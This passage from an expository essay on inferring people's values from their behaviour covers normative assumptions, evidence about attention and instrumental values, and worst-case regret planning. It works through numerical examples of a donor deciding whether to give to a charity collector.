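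So the method is guaranteed to do only as well as the behaviour allows, and that may be poorly. Suppose that, among training donors who give on 45 per cent of mornings, 70 per cent value giving at 2.2 and forget half the time, while the other 30 per cent value it at −0.20. For a new donor with the same record, the network would predict 0.7 × 2.2 + 0.3 × (−0.20), or 1.48. The two explanations are still tied, but the observer now knows how common each is.

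This information was missing when the observer had to average over planners to compute the marginal likelihood. If 30 per cent of people who want to give do so on about 45 per cent of mornings, and only 10 per cent of those who would rather keep their money give at that rate, then that record favours "wants to give" by 3 to 1. The probabilities of the various planners come from data rather than guesses.

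However, somebody has to know what the training donors want. In a simulation, we know the robot's goal because a programmer specified it. An experimenter can pay people for points in a game and assume that they want the points, but they may plan differently outside the game. Asking people what they want assumes that their answers are right. The labels therefore contain a normative assumption, and the network will reproduce any mistake in it.

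### Looking at how the person works

Armstrong expects that observers will need many assumptions to rule out all but the sensible planner–reward pairs. But he also argues that a normative assumption can be much simpler than the values it picks out. For example, the assumption "the donor wants whatever this notebook lists" fits on one line even if the list is long.

Armstrong's example is an assumption about how to find the reward function in an agent's program. An observer looks for one component that turns a history of events into a number and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If the program always acts by running the second component on the first, the observer takes the first as the reward function. Otherwise, the observer gives everything a reward of zero. The instructions for this search are short, but the resulting reward function could be millions of lines long.

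The search would not work on every program, because no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program does, and a programmer could hide the two components. It would return zero if applied to a human brain. Armstrong hopes for a richer version that includes many facts about how people work and needs to succeed only with people. His argument shows that such an assumption could be shorter than the values, but nobody has written one.

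An assumption about how an agent's internal structure relates to its values can break ties between hypotheses when no record of behaviour could. A program that stores a goal and searches for ways to achieve it has a different structure from one that lists what to do each morning, even if both produce the same policy. The observer still has to assume that a component working like a goal represents what the agent values.

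Evidence about how someone makes choices can also make marginal likelihood useful again. Suppose the donor who gives on 45 per cent of mornings wears glasses that record where they look. Over 20 mornings, the donor looks at the collector on ten and gives on nine of those, but never gives on the other ten. If the donor values giving at 2.2 but cannot give to a collector they overlook, the probability of this record, given where they looked, is 0.0387. If the donor always notices the collector and values giving at −0.20, it is about one in a million. The Bayes factor therefore favours the first hypothesis by about 37,000 to 1, whereas the number of gifts alone could not distinguish between them.

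But the glasses cannot show why the donor looked away. Someone who finds it hard to refuse might look away on purpose, which would leave the same record. Treating the missed mornings as oversights is a further assumption about what counts as a mistake.

### Inferring values from other values

Most people have never shown by their behaviour that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) uses this example to argue that behaviour reveals only a small part of what people care about. Yet we can confidently predict that a stranger would object to the scorpion, because we assume they value their health. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should likewise use people's other values, as well as their actions, to infer what they want.

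The proposal relies on the fact that people want many things only as a means to something else. Someone called Miriam may want a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. If r is the worth of the vaccination in itself, its total value to her is

V(vaccinated) = r + [V(flu) − V(no flu)] × [P(flu | vaccinated) − P(flu | not vaccinated)],

where the probabilities are the ones she believes. Suppose flu is 100 units worse for her than no flu, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The vaccination is then worth −100 × −0.06, or 6 units, apart from any discomfort. The general formula adds a similar term for each of the vaccination's other consequences.

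Knowing one of a person's values can help an observer decide whether a choice was a mistake. In De Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, the second explanation becomes more likely. Knowing what a person values can also help an observer predict their views in new situations. An observer who thinks Miriam values vaccinations for their own sake can't predict what she would think of a nasal spray that works equally well, but one who knows that she wants to avoid flu can.

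The formula assumes that people value things roughly in proportion to what they expect from them, which is an assumption about the planner. It also requires the observer to know what those people believe. If Miriam thought the vaccine cut her risk by only one percentage point, the same 6 units would mean that flu was 600 units worse than no flu. The formula also doesn't rule out the reversed reward function, because it stays true when the sign of every value is changed.

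However, once an observer has excluded reversed planners and measured people's beliefs, they can use marginal likelihood to take advantage of this structure. A hypothesis with separate values for vaccinations, seat belts and smoke alarms has three parameters, while a hypothesis that derives all three values from a desire to stay alive and healthy has perhaps one. If both fit the behaviour equally well, the Occam factor will usually penalise the second hypothesis less.

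De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do about values that rest on false beliefs. A person may want to smoke only because they think smoking has little effect on their health. An observer who knew everything about this person's beliefs and desires would still have to decide whether to help them get cigarettes. De Font-Reaulx also argues for the proposal philosophically and does not test it on data.

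### Acting while the tie remains

A helper may have to act before anyone finds the missing information. Most existing methods pick one reward function that fits the evidence and plan as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend planning against the whole set of reward functions that fit. If F is that set and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing plan x when r is the true reward function, the helper should choose

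x\* = the plan x with the smallest value of max L(r, x), taking the maximum over every r in F.

When the task is to plan on someone's behalf, the loss is the plan's regret.

Suppose a friend of the donor can set up a monthly bank transfer to the charity, send a reminder each morning, or do nothing. Two reward functions fit the evidence, and the table shows each plan's value under each function, with regret in brackets.

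| Plan | Donor wants to give | Donor would rather keep the money | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 10 (0) | −6 (6) | 6 |
| Reminder | 8 (2) | −1 (1) | 2 |
| Nothing | 4 (6) | 0 (0) | 6 |

A friend who acted on the more probable reward function would choose either the transfer or doing nothing, and could incur a regret of 6 units. The reminder is not the best plan under either reward function, but its regret is never more than 2. If the friend assigned equal probabilities to the two reward functions, averaging would select the reminder, as Lazzati and Metelli's rule does. At 90 per cent for "wants to give", averaging selects the transfer, which has an expected regret of 0.6 against 1.9 for the reminder. Lazzati and Metelli's rule still selects the reminder.

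They use the worst case because they assume the helper has no probabilities to average with. An observer who trusts a posterior should average over it instead. But when two planner–reward pairs are compatible with the same policy, the odds between them come entirely from the prior, and a helper who can't defend that prior has good reason to use the worst case.

The worst-case error also measures how much the evidence leaves undetermined. Lazzati and Metelli simulated a woman called Alice, whose preferences concern a ball, a square and a triangle that she might pass on a road. The observer had to estimate how much she preferred keeping to the right over keeping to the left, and the true answer was 0.39. One demonstration and five comparisons between routes or ways of driving left a set of reward functions that allowed any answer from −0.62 to 1.02. Since that range includes zero, the evidence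 did not establish which side of the road Alice preferred. The rule picks the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an observer who picked an arbitrary reward function from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

The rule needs normative assumptions because it protects against every reward function in the set. If the set contains both the donor's values and their exact opposite, Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies, and even the most cautious plan can lose half of what is at stake. The friend's reminder looked good only because the table left out a donor who hates being reminded and hates the charity even more.

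An observer could use marginal likelihood to discard reward functions, for example any that score less than a hundredth as much as the best. For the donors who can take a detour to avoid the collector, four detours in a row would favour the reluctant donor over the generous one by about 135 to 1, so the observer could stop planning for the generous donor. But no number of detours would rule out a third donor, who has the reluctant donor's rewards all negated and a reversed planner. The observer has to exclude that donor by assumption or keep planning for both remaining donors.
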